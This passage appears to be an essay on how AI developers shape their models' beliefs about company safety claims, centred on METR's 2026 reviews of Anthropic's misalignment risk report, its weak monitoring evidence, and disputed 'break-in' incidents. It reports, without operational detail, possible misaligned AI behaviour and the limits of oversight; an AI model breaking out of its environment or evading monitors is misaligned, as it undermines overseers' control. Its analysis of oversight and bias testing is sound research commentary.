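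METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published its review of the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

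Why the risk was low determines how long the conclusion holds. If the reason was good alignment, the next model might be safe too, provided the company trained it in the same way, but if the reason was limited ability, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model. A language model that has learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic could therefore be right about the risk in July but wrong about it the following spring.

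METR's agreement also comes from a review, not a replication. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If the report left something out, both assessments could be wrong for the same reason.

Still, METR sometimes disagrees with Anthropic's conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR disagrees this often, its agreement is stronger evidence than that of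 a site that reprints every announcement.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to add much. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

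Those ties are a reason to give METR's agreement less weight, but hardly a reason to doubt its criticism, which went against the interests Gyges describes. A reader can therefore be more confident that the report was inadequate than that the risk was low.

The order of events also affects what a model can know.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date to which the risk rating applies |
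| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| 9 September | Anthropic describes a fourth break-in and assesses all four |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment claim |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the claim about automated research |

A model whose training text ended in late August would have seen Anthropic's risk rating but not METR's review of it. It could still give the rating's date and source, and look for later assessments if it can search. A good answer in December would be that Anthropic rated the risk low as of July, that METR tentatively agreed because the models' abilities were limited but found Anthropic's case inadequate, and that neither assessment covers newer models. "METR confirms that Claude is safe" and "METR rejects Anthropic's risk report" would each leave out half of METR's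 finding.

### Who should decide what a model believes about its developer?

If developers teach models to weigh safety claims, each company will influence what its own model believes about it, as Anthropic would with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT. Each company benefits when people think its models are safe and its rivals' are not, and all of them may benefit when people think the risks are manageable. A company could promote these beliefs without planting a false claim by teaching its model that company reports are reliable and forum posts aren't, which sounds like ordinary quality control.

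The companies' own accounts of events give some reason for concern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress about the break-ins. In the letter, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. If Anthropic had trained Claude to treat its official statements as settled, Claude would have learned the letter's version first and might have kept it.

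Developers already decide which pages to keep and which documents to add, so leaving the training text alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on documents about its constitution, though the stated purpose is to improve Claude's conduct. A more promising response is for developers to publish their criteria for judging claims and test the resulting models for balance across viewpoints.

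Published criteria would help outsiders object to a rule that favours official sources, or ask for one that discounts any company's unsupported claims about its own products. But they would also need to know how the company applied the rule, and much of that evidence is confidential. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR had extensive access to internal data and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down, but it leaves readers unable to check the conclusions.

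Tests for balance can catch some kinds of favouritism but miss others. A tester could give a model the same safety claim with the same evidence and change only the company's name. If the model accepted the claim 70% of the time when it came from the model's own developer and 50% of the time when it came from a rival, the test would reveal the bias. But if the model accepted reassuring claims from every company 70% of the time and equally well-supported warnings only 30% of the time, the test would miss that bias. To detect it, the tester would also have to vary whether the claim was reassuring or a warning.

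Direct questions can miss a bias too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect on questions further from politics, but it still changed the models' behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias. A model could likewise discuss AI risk even-handedly and then recommend too little monitoring when a firm asks it to plan a budget. Tests would have to include such tasks, chosen by someone other than the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them.

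Balance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model could pass a balance test by giving every safety claim and its opposite equal weight, even when the evidence clearly supports one of them. On Anthropic's risk rating, it might report that one side calls the models safe and another calls them dangerous, and leave out METR's actual view. A better test would use claims that have since been settled, such as whether a company's reported detection rate held up in an independent trial, and check whether the model had put the right amount of confidence in them beforehand. Few claims about catastrophic risk have been settled yet. On that topic, public criteria and balanced tests can limit a developer's influence, but they can't show that the model's beliefs are right.
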